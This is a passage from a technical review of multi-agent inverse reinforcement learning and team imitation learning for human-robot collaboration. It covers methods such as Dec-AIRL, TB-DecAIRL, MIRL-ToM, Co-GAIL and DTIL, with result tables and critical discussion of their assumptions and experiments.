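| Fires, two agents, Dec-AIRL | 16.87 | 16.87 | n/a | 33.74 | 30.37 |
| Fires, up to three agents, oDec-AIRL | 12.36 | 9.27 | 8.27 | 29.90 | 37.86 |
| Fires, three agents, Dec-AIRL | 10.33 | 10.33 | 10.33 | 30.99 | 35.73 |
| Table, robot and person, oDec-AIRL | 19.61 | 13.20 | n/a | 32.81 | 4.06 |
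| Table, robot and person, Dec-AIRL | 16.34 | 16.34 | n/a | 32.68 | 1.74 |

In the table task, the person was active for 13.2 steps instead of 16.3, or 19% fewer. But the table took 20% longer to finish, and the two members' combined steps hardly changed. The open policy moves work from the person to the robot, which is worthwhile only if saving the person one step matters more than avoiding about one step of delay.

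The reward used for scoring includes a penalty for each step that the person is present, which Dec-AIRL cannot avoid. The gap between 4.06 and 1.74 therefore shows the benefit of being able to leave the person out, but it isn't evidence that oDec-AIRL recovered the reward more accurately.

In the physical pilot, six people each assembled the table twice with a Franka robot arm, following a different order of subtasks each time. The robot worked alone at first and then asked for help through a pop-up window.

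| | First task order | Second task order |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the table | 386.8 s | 348.4 s |
| Person's time after the call | 329.5 s | 271.8 s |
| Part of the task before the call | 14.8% | 22.0% |

The researchers report an average saving of 18.39%, the mean of the last row, which compares the person's time with the length of the same task. No closed team assembled the table, though one might have finished sooner. If openness had also lengthened the physical task by 20%, a closed team would have needed about 306 seconds on average, and the 301 seconds that people spent in the pilot would have been a saving of about 2%.

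The demonstrations that taught the robot when to call the person came from a Python script, not from real teams. Sengadu Suresh explains in the dissertation that the script was designed to minimise the person's time and effort while completing the task optimally, so the value placed on the person's time came from the script's designers. In the pilot, the researchers encouraged participants to follow the policy the algorithm had learned for the human. All the trials succeeded, so the robot can carry out an open plan with a cooperative partner. The experiments tested arrivals but not departures, although Sengadu Suresh argues that the method applies equally to both.

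### A belief about a teammate's condition

A partner can also stay at the belt but begin to work differently. In 2025, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues introduced TB-DecMDP, a model in which each agent has a type that can change during the job, for instance from fresh to tired. Each agent knows its own type but only has a belief about its teammate's, and its policy depends on this belief and its local state.

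In the dissertation, Sengadu Suresh writes agent i's belief update as

b′ᵢ(θ′ⱼ) = β Σ Fᵢ(θ′ⱼ | aⱼ, θⱼ) bᵢ(θⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the teammate's current type, θ′ⱼ the next one, and aⱼ the action agent i has just observed. The sum runs over the possible current types, and β makes the new probabilities add up to one. F combines how types change over time with what an action reveals about them, which a Bayesian filter usually keeps separate.

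For example, suppose the robot gives its partner a 10% chance of being tired, then sees the partner stand idle. For an idle partner, F gives a probability of 0.3 that someone who was fresh is now tired, and 0.9 that someone who was tired is still tired. The robot's new belief that its partner is tired is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. A second idle step raises it to 0.52 and a third to 0.61. If the partner instead makes a gesture that only tired people make, the belief rises to 1 immediately.

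The learning algorithm, TB-DecAIRL, uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU) for this step, a small neural network that carries memory from one observation to the next. Sengadu Suresh trained the GRU in advance on simulated behaviour labelled with the correct type at each step. The GRU's predictions were nearly identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian update.

The rest of the method resembles Dec-AIRL. The belief module turns each demonstration into a sequence of beliefs, and the discriminator compares the learned team with the experts on states, actions and beliefs together. The learned reward and the policy trained on it therefore depend on the teammate's apparent type.

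Training the belief module in this design requires the types. A camera can record the position of a person's hand but not whether the person feels tired. Sengadu Suresh acknowledges this problem and uses simulated pairs of people for the demonstrations.

### The likelihood bound and its assumption

The dissertation also gives a theorem about how well the learned reward R explains the demonstrations X compared with an expert reward Rᴱ. If each agent's discriminator is within ε of the expert's, the difference in log-likelihood satisfies

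LL(X | Rᴱ) − LL(X | R) ≤ 8|X|Nε / [1 − γ(1 − δ/2)]

where |X| is the number of trajectories and N the number of agents. The constant δ, which is less than 1, comes from the assumption that belief updates act as a contraction, meaning that each change in the belief is at most δ times the previous one. The idle partner fits this assumption with δ = 0.6, since the belief rises by 0.26, then 0.156, then 0.094.

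With two agents, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.6, the bound for one trajectory is 0.48. The expert reward then makes the trajectory at most 1.6 times as likely as the learned reward does. Without the contraction, the same reasoning gives 1 − γ in the denominator and a bound of 3.2, or a factor of about 25. (Both figures follow the proof in leaving out the normalising sum Z.)

If the belief update is a contraction, the robot's belief settles, and each change is smaller than the last. But when a partner who has worked steadily for an hour tires, the robot's belief ought to change suddenly, and it ought to do so again when the partner recovers. The contraction assumption therefore fails in the situation for which Sengadu Suresh designed the model.

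The theorem also doesn't show that the algorithm finds what the demonstrators wanted. In the proof, the expert reward is the discriminator's training signal at D = 0.5, which is zero for every action. A small difference from this expert reward is therefore evidence about the policies, as with Dec-AIRL.

### Sorting beside a tired partner

Sengadu Suresh used the onion-sorting task again to test TB-DecAIRL. In the simulated demonstrations, one sorter occasionally rests and the other speeds up to compensate. The person has two extra actions, a thumbs-down for "tired" and a thumbs-up for "recovered", and the robot can switch its fast mode on and off. The score is +1 for each onion sorted correctly and −1 for each mistake.

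| Average of 1,000 episodes | Expert | TB-DecAIRL | Dec-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions sorted | 64 | 56 | 45 |
| Episode reward | 64 | 55.7 | 43.2 |

The team using TB-DecAIRL sorted 24% more onions than the team using Dec-AIRL and closed a little over half of the gap to the expert. Almost all of the improvement came from speed, because both teams made very few mistakes.

Sengadu Suresh attributes the improvement to the belief about the partner's type. Dec-AIRL's robot used only its own local state, which had no variable for the partner's latest gesture. Adding that variable would have let the robot recognize when to speed up without any belief, so the fairest baseline is a version of Dec-AIRL that includes it. Another useful comparison would be a robot that always works fast. The fast mode uses more energy and is riskier for a person working nearby, but the score doesn't account for energy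 or risk, so this robot might have done as well as TB-DecAIRL or better.

Five people who hadn't worked on the research then sorted onions beside a UR3e arm. Each completed six rounds of 15 onions, the first three with TB-DecAIRL and the last three with Dec-AIRL. Sengadu Suresh reports that TB-DecAIRL significantly improved on the baseline, and Sengadu Suresh and colleagues (2025) also report higher throughput. The fixed order makes the comparison less reliable, because practice would have helped Dec-AIRL, which came last, while real tiredness would have hurt it.

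Real tiredness probably played little part in the trials, since the robot took about seven seconds per onion and could have sorted all 15 alone in under two minutes. Participants showed the camera a thumbs-down, stood idle for a few steps, then showed a thumbs-up and resumed. The trials therefore tested whether the robot adapts to an announced change, but hardly tested whether it can infer a condition that its partner hasn't announced.

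Inference would be harder because the same behaviour can have several causes. In the two-person recordings, a sorter also stood idle to let the partner reach in. A robot that mistook this courtesy for fatigue would speed up just as the other person was about to reach for the belt. To find the cause, the robot could ask, or do something that prompts a revealing response. Sengadu Suresh notes that the model doesn't rule this out, but the experiments relied on people volunteering the information.

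Research on cooperative video games has gone further with inference. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that infers its teammate's strategy during play and adapts to it. In a demanding version of Overcooked, with three cooking stations and two recipes, the agent worked with people it had not encountered in training. They preferred it to the alternatives for its fluency and trustworthiness. Inferring strategy from a player's choice of actions may not reveal fatigue, though, because a tired sorter may do the same things as before, only more slowly or less carefully.

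### Does a tired partner change the reward?

The onion test is scored the same way whether or not anyone is tired, since the team still wants correctly sorted onions. But TB-DecAIRL learns a reward that depends on the partner's type. Such a reward can reproduce the right behaviour for a reason that won't hold with another partner.

A robot might sort one onion per period at normal speed and two in fast mode, with each onion worth 1. Working fast beside an active person carries a risk that the team values at −3. If the person is active with probability q, fast mode is worth 2 − 3q and normal speed is worth 1, so the robot should speed up when q is below one third. With a tired partner who is active 10% of the time, fast mode is better by 0.7. With a fresh partner who is active 90% of the time, it is worse by 1.7. The same reward explains both choices, and whether the partner is tired or fresh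 matters only because it helps the robot predict what the partner will do.

An algorithm that receives the type could instead learn that speeding up is worth 0.7 beside a tired person and −1.7 beside a fresh one, which fits the demonstrations equally well. The two rewards lead to different behavior when the robot meets a tired person who keeps working and is active 80% of the time. Fast mode is worth −0.4 under the original reward, so the robot stays at normal speed, but it is worth 0.7 under the type-dependent reward, so the robot speeds up next to a moving hand.

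Fatigue can also affect what a person is able to do. Görür and Rosman (2019), who study how to choose among ready-made robot policies, define a worker's type by expertise, stamina, attention and collaborativeness. At least the first three concern ability more than goals. *FABRIC* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2021), a later framework, handles short-term changes, such as a loss of motivation, at a separate level of adaptation.

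A recording may not show whether ability or motivation has changed. Suppose a sorter bins 95% of bad onions in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of binning roughly halve, from 2.9 to 1.4. The sorter may care about half as much, may choose about half as reliably, or may have begun to overlook blemishes because of tired eyes. If the team now cares less, the robot could let more bad onions pass. If the sorter is overlooking blemishes, the robot should check the onions the sorter puts back. Marking the bad onions would help separate these explanations, because a sorter who had only been overlooking blemishes would go back to binning 95%.

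Fatigue does sometimes belong in the reward. A tired worker may come to value rest more than sorting another onion, and would then choose to stop even if they could continue at full speed without mistakes. Evidence for this has to come from choices that don't depend on ability, such as whether to take an optional break.

TB-DecMDP treats changes of type, such as tiring, as external events that the team's actions don't influence. If a short pause every 20 minutes kept the sorter fresh, a robot planning with this model would have no reason to suggest one. *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) gives human fatigue and trust their own Markov decision processes and combines them with models of the robot and the task, so a planner can consider fatigue when it assigns work. The model assumes that the robot can observe fatigue and trust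 directly. The paper leaves the case where they are hidden to future work.

Sengadu Suresh suggests that a robot could respond to a tired partner by calling a replacement. This would require combining the two extensions, since TB-DecMDP has a fixed team and the oDec-MDP has no types. The robot would also need to know how the team weighs a fresh worker's time against a tired worker's rest. Neither set of scripted demonstrations included that choice.

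## Do the teammates share one reward?

Teammates usually share a goal, but each may also care about their own effort, safety or credit for the work. For example, a tired sorter may want to stop while the partner wants to finish the batch. Dec-AIRL can't represent this disagreement because it assumes a common reward.

### What a common reward gets wrong

Suppose two workers would each gain 3 if a heavy box were moved, but whoever moved it would lose 4 in effort. Moving the box would leave the pair 2 better off in total but the mover 1 worse off, so neither worker moves it. An analyst who assumes that the workers share one reward would infer that the box isn't worth moving. A robot trained on this reward would also leave the box where it is, although both workers would benefit if the robot moved it.

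Credit causes a different problem, because a reward for the team's total score doesn't depend on who scores. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports on people who collected targets in a game alongside different AI partners. One participant praised a partner that "would get out of the way and let me grab the target", even though the team gets the target either way. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), task performance may only weakly predict which AI teammates people prefer. This evidence concerns which partners people like, not what they try to achieve while working, but it suggests that the team's score leaves out something people care about.

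A common reward defined on joint actions could include one person's effort, for example by subtracting 5 whenever that person lifts something heavy. But this would imply that the partner minds that effort just as much and would do as much to prevent it.

### Unwilling or unable?

In a hypothetical recording, Ana and Ben unload a van. The team's reward is 4 for moving a heavy box straight away, 3 for leaving it for Ana to move later, and −6 for dropping it. Ben leaves nearly all the heavy boxes to Ana.

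Perhaps lifting a heavy box takes effort that lowers Ben's own reward by c and nobody else's. Taking one is then worth 4 − c to him, or 1 − c more than leaving it. Or perhaps he doesn't mind the effort but drops a heavy box with probability d. Taking one is then worth 4(1 − d) − 6d = 4 − 10d, which is 1 − 10d more than leaving it. An effort penalty of 5 and a drop rate of 50% both make the difference −4, so under the softmax rule Ben takes 1.8% of the heavy boxes in either case. Any mixture with c + 10d = 5 fits equally well.

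If the recording contains 40 heavy boxes, there is a 48% chance that Ben takes none of them, in which case the recording provides no information about how often he drops them. Even one successful lift would be weak evidence of ability, since a person who drops half the boxes still has a 50% chance of succeeding on any one lift.

A shift without Ana would help distinguish the two explanations. If leaving a box during that shift lowers the team's reward by 3 because nobody else will move it, both explanations predict that Ben takes 88% of the heavy boxes. But he drops half of them under one explanation and none under the other.

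*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) discusses the same ambiguity in a household where a person leaves a bulky object to the robot. The method describes the partner by a list of capabilities, each either present or absent. An action has no effect if the partner lacks a capability it requires. The method proposes many such lists, simulates how the team would do the task under each, and favours those whose simulations resemble what happened.

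This works because the method takes the goal and the reward as known. IRL usually does the reverse, taking people's abilities as known and inferring the reward. If Ben leaves all the heavy boxes, this method will infer that he can't lift them, while IRL will infer that he doesn't want to.

Tisnikar and colleagues also collected 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked. The players often departed from the single plan the simulation produced for each list of capabilities. Using a varied set of plans for each list gave substantially better estimates, because the method was less likely to misclassify an unusual strategy as an inability.

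### When teammates don't know each other's goals

If Ben's effort cost is private, Ana may not know about it when they first work together. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, allow for this. Their method, MIRL-ToM, assumes that each member works out what the others want by watching them during the task. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others.)

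The analyst starts by writing a few baseline profiles, which are reward functions that a team member might plausibly have. One might describe somebody who cares only about their own part of the job, and another somebody who mainly wants to help. MIRL-ToM then has two phases:

1. It goes through the recording and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each profile would seem to a teammate who had seen the actions so far.
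2. It fits a maximum-entropy reward to one member at a time. This requires simulating the team, and in the simulation the other member behaves according to the profile probabilities from the first phase.

The method learns a separate reward for each team member. It doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium of the whole team, and it can fit the members' rewards in parallel.

Wu and colleagues tested it in a simulated rescue where a medic and an explorer search a grid for victims. Only the medic can treat victims and call for help, and both must be in the same place to evacuate someone. The demonstrations were 16 trajectories of 25 steps each, from simulated agents that knew each other's rewards. The table compares some of the true reward weights with those the method learned from three starting points.

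| Weight | True value | Learned, given the teammate's true reward | Learned, profiles: true, opposite, random | Learned, profiles: random, task only, social only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: treat victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
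| Explorer: go to a call for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The medic's learned weights hardly depended on the profiles, but they were wrong in the same way each time. The learned reward was about as high for waiting as for evacuating people, presumably because the real medic often had to wait for the explorer. The explorer's weights varied widely. Even the method that was given the teammate's true reward made large errors, so a poor model of the teammate can't be the only cause.

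The behaviour matched better than the weights. For the explorer, the learned rewards in the last two columns reproduced the demonstrated feature counts about as closely as the true reward did when the researchers re-simulated it. For the medic, the counts were two to three times as far off.

The choice of profiles mattered most when it was badly wrong. When each agent always assumed that its teammate had exactly the opposite goals, the learned weights never settled. Including the opposite profile as one of three did not prevent them from settling, because the agents' actions soon made it look improbable. An analyst can therefore include some implausible profiles, as long as others are reasonably close to the truth. Wu and colleagues suggest adding the learned rewards to the set of profiles and repeating the process until nothing changes.

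In a second experiment, the simulated agents didn't know each other's rewards. They began by giving equal probability to the true, opposite and random profiles, and updated these beliefs as they worked. The learned rewards again closely reproduced the agents' behaviour. The paper reports the feature counts for this experiment but not the weights, so the result shows that the method can imitate such agents but doesn't show that it recovered their rewards. The method hasn't been tested on human data.

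### Separating altruism from a person's own goals

MIRL-ToM might find that the explorer likes going to calls for help. This doesn't reveal whether the explorer cares about the medic's success or simply enjoys being useful. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell such motives apart. They write the reward that member i of an n-person group maximises as

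Rᵢ = rᵢ + [ηᵢ / (n − 1)] Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is the member's own (intrinsic) reward, the sum runs over the rewards of the other members, and ηᵢ is the member's level of altruism. In a pair, a level of 0 means pure self-interest, 1 means caring about the partner as much as oneself, and −1 means valuing harm to the partner as much as one's own gain. If every member's level is n − 1, they all have the same reward. A common reward is therefore the special case in which everyone cares fully about everyone else.

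One pair's behaviour can't determine both parts. Suppose Ana takes 88% of the heavy boxes she could leave to Ben, which under the softmax rule means that taking one is worth 2 more to her than leaving it. She may enjoy lifting, with r = 2 and η = 0. Or she may be indifferent to lifting, with r = 0 and η = 0.4, because sparing Ben an effort of 5 is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to her.

Ana next works with Cleo, who loses only 1 unit of reward for each box she lifts. If Ana enjoys lifting, she will still take 88% of the boxes. If she was sparing Ben, the difference falls to 0.4 and she will take about 60%. The two pairings give values for r + 5η and r + η, from which the analyst can solve for r and η. The analyst also has to infer how much reward Ben and Cleo lose by lifting, so it helps to watch them work together as well.

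Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this result. If each member appears in two groups whose other members affect what happens next in sufficiently different ways, the demonstrations determine every level of altruism exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. In the best case, one extra person and three groups are enough. The proof assumes that everyone follows a quantal response equilibrium and that the analyst knows how reliably they choose. The partners must also have something at stake, because if nothing Ana does matters to Ben or Cleo, the analyst can't learn from the demonstrations how much she cares about them.

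The researchers' main method first estimates each group's policies, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a softmax response to the others. It doesn't require the demonstrators to be exactly in equilibrium. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef wants to deliver dishes, one wants to cook, and one wants both. After learning, an AI partner replaced one chef and tried to act with a chosen level of altruism towards the other chef. In the table, 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the score for random guessing.

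| Demonstrations and method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, main method | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| One pair, main method | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| One pair, MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

All three had the same total number of demonstrations, so the improvement between the second row and the first came from varying the pairs. When the AI used MAMQL's rewards, making it more altruistic didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes hurt, because those rewards misrepresented what the chef wanted.

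In random three-player games, using four groups reduced the main method's error in altruism from 0.352 to 0.024. The error of a second method, which assumes an exact quantal response equilibrium, fell only from 0.059 to 0.040. The second method depended much less on the extra groups, but the simulated agents followed the model it assumes, and real people may not.

The model also assumes that members know each other's intrinsic rewards, which MIRL-ToM does not require, and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone. It further assumes that swapping two members doesn't change how the task works. This excludes differences in ability, so if Ben drops boxes because his grip is weak, the method would have to attribute this to his preferences. It also excludes most teams of a person and a robot arm.

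### A test for efficient coordination

Before inferring separate rewards, an analyst might want to check whether the members are coordinating. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, give a test for whether any set of individual utilities could make a group's recorded choices Pareto-efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. They developed it for groups of drones that try to stay hard to track by radar, but it applies to any group whose members share a limited resource, provided that the limit is linear.

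The analyst needs recordings from several occasions with different trade-offs. Suppose Ben divides his time between sorting onions and packing crates. On Monday an onion takes him one minute and a crate two, and on Tuesday the times are reversed. He sorts 4 onions and packs 8 crates on Monday, then sorts 8 onions and packs 4 crates on Tuesday, working 20 minutes each day. But Tuesday's combination would have taken only 16 minutes on Monday, and Monday's would have taken only 16 on Tuesday. If Ben always prefers to get more done, no fixed utility can explain both choices.

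The general test looks for a utility uₜ and a positive value of time kₜ for each member on each occasion t, such that for every pair of occasions

uₛ − uₜ ≤ kₜ αₜ · (βₛ − βₜ)

where αₜ lists the minutes each job takes and βₜ lists how much of each job the member did. For Ben, this requires Tuesday's utility to be below Monday's and Monday's to be below Tuesday's, which is impossible. A linear program can check quickly whether suitable numbers exist. The result extends Afriat's theorem, which economists use to test whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with a utility function.

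Passing the test doesn't show that the group has a common reward, because the test is for Pareto efficiency, which Snow and Krishnamurthy describe as less restrictive than agreement on a common utility. Nor does it show that the members respond to each other, because each inequality involves only one member's choices. If Ana and Ben each had a fixed allowance of time and used it sensibly, they would pass even if they had never met. The model also gives each person a utility that depends only on their own work, so it can't represent the harm from a collision.

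The trade-offs also have to vary, because any recording passes the test if every job takes the same time every day. Even when they do vary, passing the test doesn't determine the utilities, since any transformation that preserves their order fits equally well. For noisy data, the researchers add a statistical version that limits how often the test wrongly rejects an efficient group. In their simulations, agents that chose at random became more likely to pass as the noise increased.

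### How much of the job a person wants to do

The methods so far analyse recordings of finished work. A robot could also learn during the job which parts its partner prefers. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, use the example of unloading a dishwasher with someone who would rather handle the glasses themselves. They call their model Interactive Contribution Preference Learning. In their experiments, the team's reward is a sum of three terms:

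R = R(task) + R(robot) + R(human)

The task term depends on both members' actions, and each individual term depends only on that member's actions. The robot knows the first two terms and has to infer the third. Both members try to maximise the whole sum, so they still share one reward, but it has separate terms for the task and for each member.

The robot updates its belief about the human term after each action, assuming that the person expects it to respond as well as possible. For example, if the person reaches for a heavy object that takes two to lift, the robot treats this as a sign that they want to move it together. One version of the robot also chooses actions that give the person a chance to reveal more about their preferences.

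In simulation, pairs cleared away objects that differed in weight and fragility. The approach improved performance with some types of simulated partner, but with partners who deliberately acted as teachers, it did worse than a rival method designed for such partners. Five people then tried it in a pilot. In the third and last round, teams with the information-seeking robot earned 86% of the best possible reward, compared with 72% for the version that didn't seek information and 62% for a robot that learned one joint reward without separating the terms. The pilot was too small for statistical tests, and the joint-reward robot also started without knowing the task term, so separating the terms may not explain the whole difference.

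Zhao and colleagues suggest reading the individual terms as costs. For example, a robot with a two-finger gripper might have a low reward for picking up glasses because it could drop them. This treats a lack of ability as a dislike, which is harmless until the robot gets a better gripper. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the human term can't express preferences about what the robot does, so a person who unloads the glasses because they don't trust the robot with them would appear to enjoy the task.

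### Choosing between one reward and several

Whether to assume a shared reward depends on what the robot will do with the learned reward and how varied the recordings are. The table shows how many unknown rewards there are per state for two sorters with six actions each, before the rewards are restricted to a few features.

| Reward model | Unknowns per state | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|
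| One common reward | 36 | Joint recordings, and a reason to believe that members' interests don't conflict |
| One reward per member | 72 | Recordings that show who did what, and enough variation to compare the members' rewards |
| A common term plus individual terms | 48 (36 + 6 + 6) | Changes of partner, and choices in which one member can spare another some effort |

Two sorters' policies provide only ten comparisons per state, so all three models need features or other restrictions. A common reward is the easiest to learn and may be good enough if the robot will do the same job with the same kind of partner.

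Fitting a separate reward to each member can check whether the team shares one. In a cooperative simulation, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly identical rewards for both agents without requiring them to match. Different rewards don't necessarily mean that the members want different things, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look different. The result also depends on the features used. Zhang and colleagues' method rewards only the state the agents reach, so it would miss Ben's effort unless the state recorded who had lifted the box.

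In the third model, it can also be unclear whether Ben's effort cost of 5 belongs in his individual term or the common term. Moving it from one to the other doesn't change what Ben does, but it can change what Ana does. Suppose one of them has to lift a box immediately, and Ana's effort cost for coming over and lifting it is 2. She will come if Ben's effort is part of the common reward, and she won't if it is private and she cares only about the task and her own effort. Unless the recordings include choices like this, they can't be used to tell which term is right.

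The distinction matters when a robot takes Ben's place. If the robot uses a common reward that includes Ben's effort, or a copy of Ben's own reward, lifting a heavy box is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so it leaves the box to Ana, which is worth 3. If the analyst has kept Ben's cost separate, the robot can replace it with its own. With a 2% drop rate and no effort cost, lifting is worth 3.8, and the robot takes the box. It makes the same choice whether Ben was unwilling or unable to lift heavy boxes. But if the robot takes Ana's place and works beside Ben, it needs to know whether he was unwilling or unable before it leaves him a heavy box.

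## Copying the team, or learning from the person during the task

A robot that copied Ben would leave the heavy boxes to Ana, even if it could lift them easily. The main drawback of imitation learning without a reward is that the robot repeats what people did without any representation of what it was for. But copying avoids the ambiguities of inferring a reward, and it works well for many jobs. Alternatively, the robot can start work before it knows the reward and learn it from Ana during the task. She can react to the robot, unlike people in a recording.

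### Copying people who work in different ways

The simplest way to copy one member of a two-person team is to train the robot in that person's role while replaying the partner's recorded actions. The replayed partner never reacts to the robot, so the robot doesn't learn what happens when it does something new. MA-GAIL avoids this by training both roles together, but the learned pair tends to settle on the strategies that are easiest to carry out.

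Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021), in *Co-GAIL*, extended MA-GAIL to cover all the strategies in the demonstrations. One network chooses actions for both the person and the robot. Besides the state, it receives a strategy code z, which is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, ψ, estimates the code from the recent history h, made up of the last few states and the person's latest action. Two extra losses tie the codes to real strategies:

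code loss = E‖ψ(h) − z‖

action loss = E‖πᴴ(s, ψ(h)) − aᴴ‖

Here πᴴ is the part of the policy that controls the simulated person, and aᴴ is what a real person did in the recording. The code loss applies to simulated behaviour and is small only if ψ can recover the code from what the simulated person does, so the policy's behaviour must depend on the code. The action loss applies to the recordings and helps the policy learn rare strategies. Suppose people hand an object over 90 times on the left and 10 times on the right. With the code loss alone, every code could stand for a slightly different handover on the left. The action loss stays high until some codes stand for handovers on the right.

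In use, the simulated person is no longer needed. The robot keeps estimating its real partner's code and acts accordingly.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. The first is a treasure game in which one player holds down a button to unlock a room while the other fetches the treasure. The second is a handover. In the third, the pair puts an object in a drawer that either of them can open. The robot's partner was either a replayed recording or one of four people using a control interface. The success rates for live users are averages across the four people.

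| Task and partner | Behaviour cloning | MA-GAIL | Co-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure game, replayed | 21.1% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Treasure game, live | 62.5% | 52.5% | 88.8% |
| Handover, replayed | 13.3% | 23.7% | 43.9% |
| Handover, live | 28.8% | 32.5% | 72.5% |
| Drawer, replayed | 15.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| Drawer, live | 10.0% | 28.8% | 61.3% |

MA-GAIL did much better with its own simulated partner, completing 99.2% of handovers, compared with 81.2% for Co-GAIL. A robot's score with its training partner can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work with others.

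Each of the four live users made 20 attempts per method and task. The differences are large for such a small group, but four users can't represent the range of habits in a workforce. Wang and colleagues also had to decide in advance whether the person or the robot would lead. Co-GAIL assumes that the robot sees the full state, which may be why it came last in Dec-AIRL's feeding test, where its information about the state was inaccurate.

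### Inferring what each teammate intends

Co-GAIL's codes have no built-in meaning. The method also treats every demonstration as worth copying, although real teams sometimes coordinate badly. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) gives the example of Alice and Rob, who have to carry boxes to a flag, with two people needed for each box. If Alice goes to the box at the top left and Rob to the one at the bottom left, both end up waiting.

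An IRL algorithm that assumes joint optimality would have to find a reward that makes this waiting worthwhile. Seo and Unhelkar's method, Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), can infer instead that the two were heading for different boxes. It gives each teammate a hidden mental state xᵢ, here the next destination, and learns two things about them:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ), how they act when they have a given destination

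Tᵢ(xᵢ′ | s, xᵢ, a, s′), how they change their mind

BTIL infers the hidden destinations much as expectation-maximisation infers the missing parts of a recording. It also keeps a probability distribution over the models, which helps when there are few demonstrations. The user must supply the list of possible destinations, the task's transition probabilities and, if possible, the correct destinations for some of the recordings.

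In the simulated box task, 49% of the training demonstrations were suboptimal. Seo and Unhelkar measured how far each learned policy was from the true one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and random behaviour scored 0.14. With 20 labelled demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored 0.15, MA-GAIL at least 0.21, and BTIL 0.07. Adding 180 unlabelled demonstrations lowered BTIL's score to 0.05. The test favoured BTIL because the simulated teammates followed the kind of model it assumes.

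Seo and Unhelkar then recorded 33 people, each working with an AI teammate on a screen. In the box task, BTIL got the person's destination wrong at 14% of time steps when all the training data had destination labels, and at 20% when a fifth of it did. Random guessing was wrong at 72%. In a second task, where each person could carry a rubbish bag alone, BTIL's error rates were higher, at 30% with all the labels and 42% with a fifth of them. To get the labels, the researchers regularly prompted people to choose their next destination, which may have made their intentions more stable than usual. The experiment did not test whether a robot that recognised people's intentions would be a better partner.

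### Larger tasks and partial views

BTIL assumes that everyone sees the whole state, and it stores policies in tables, which limits it to small problems. Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, address both limitations with Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL). They illustrate the first with a team that has jobs at two conveyor belts and whose members see only their immediate surroundings. If everyone goes to the same belt, nobody looks after the other.

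DTIL models the task as a Dec-POMDP. Each teammate has a high-level policy ζᵢ(xᵢ | oᵢ, xᵢ⁻), which chooses a subtask from the current observation and the previous subtask, and a low-level policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, xᵢ), which chooses actions to carry it out. The subtask is a small memory, so a sorter who has started to fetch a crate can keep going even when the crate is out of view.

Training repeats three steps:

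1. For each teammate, find the most probable sequence of subtasks behind the recorded actions.
2. Run the current policies in a simulator to collect new experience.
3. Update both policies so that the learned teammates combine observations, subtasks and actions as often as the demonstrators did.

The third step uses IQ-Learn, which, like MAMQL, learns the long-run values of actions instead of training a discriminator. In principle, these values can be used to recover a reward for each teammate at each level. Seo and Unhelkar mention this, but they tested DTIL on its behaviour and its recognition of subtasks. DTIL is not designed to learn a single shared team reward.

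Because DTIL infers each teammate's subtasks separately, it scales much better than BTIL. With four teammates and five possible subtasks, each time step takes on the order of 5⁸ = 390,625 operations in BTIL, but 4 × 5² = 100 in DTIL.

The experiments used 50 demonstrations per task, all from simulated agents. The table gives average task rewards. "Separate IQ-Learn" copies each teammate independently and has no subtasks.

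| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | MA-GAIL | Separate IQ-Learn | DTIL | DTIL, 20% of subtasks labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two work sites | 24.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Three work sites | 28.7 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Moving boxes | −99 | −150 | −150 | −107 | −108 | −99 |
| Flood rescue | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| StarCraft, Protoss team | 18.0 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.9 | n/a |
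| StarCraft, Terran team | 11.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 | n/a |

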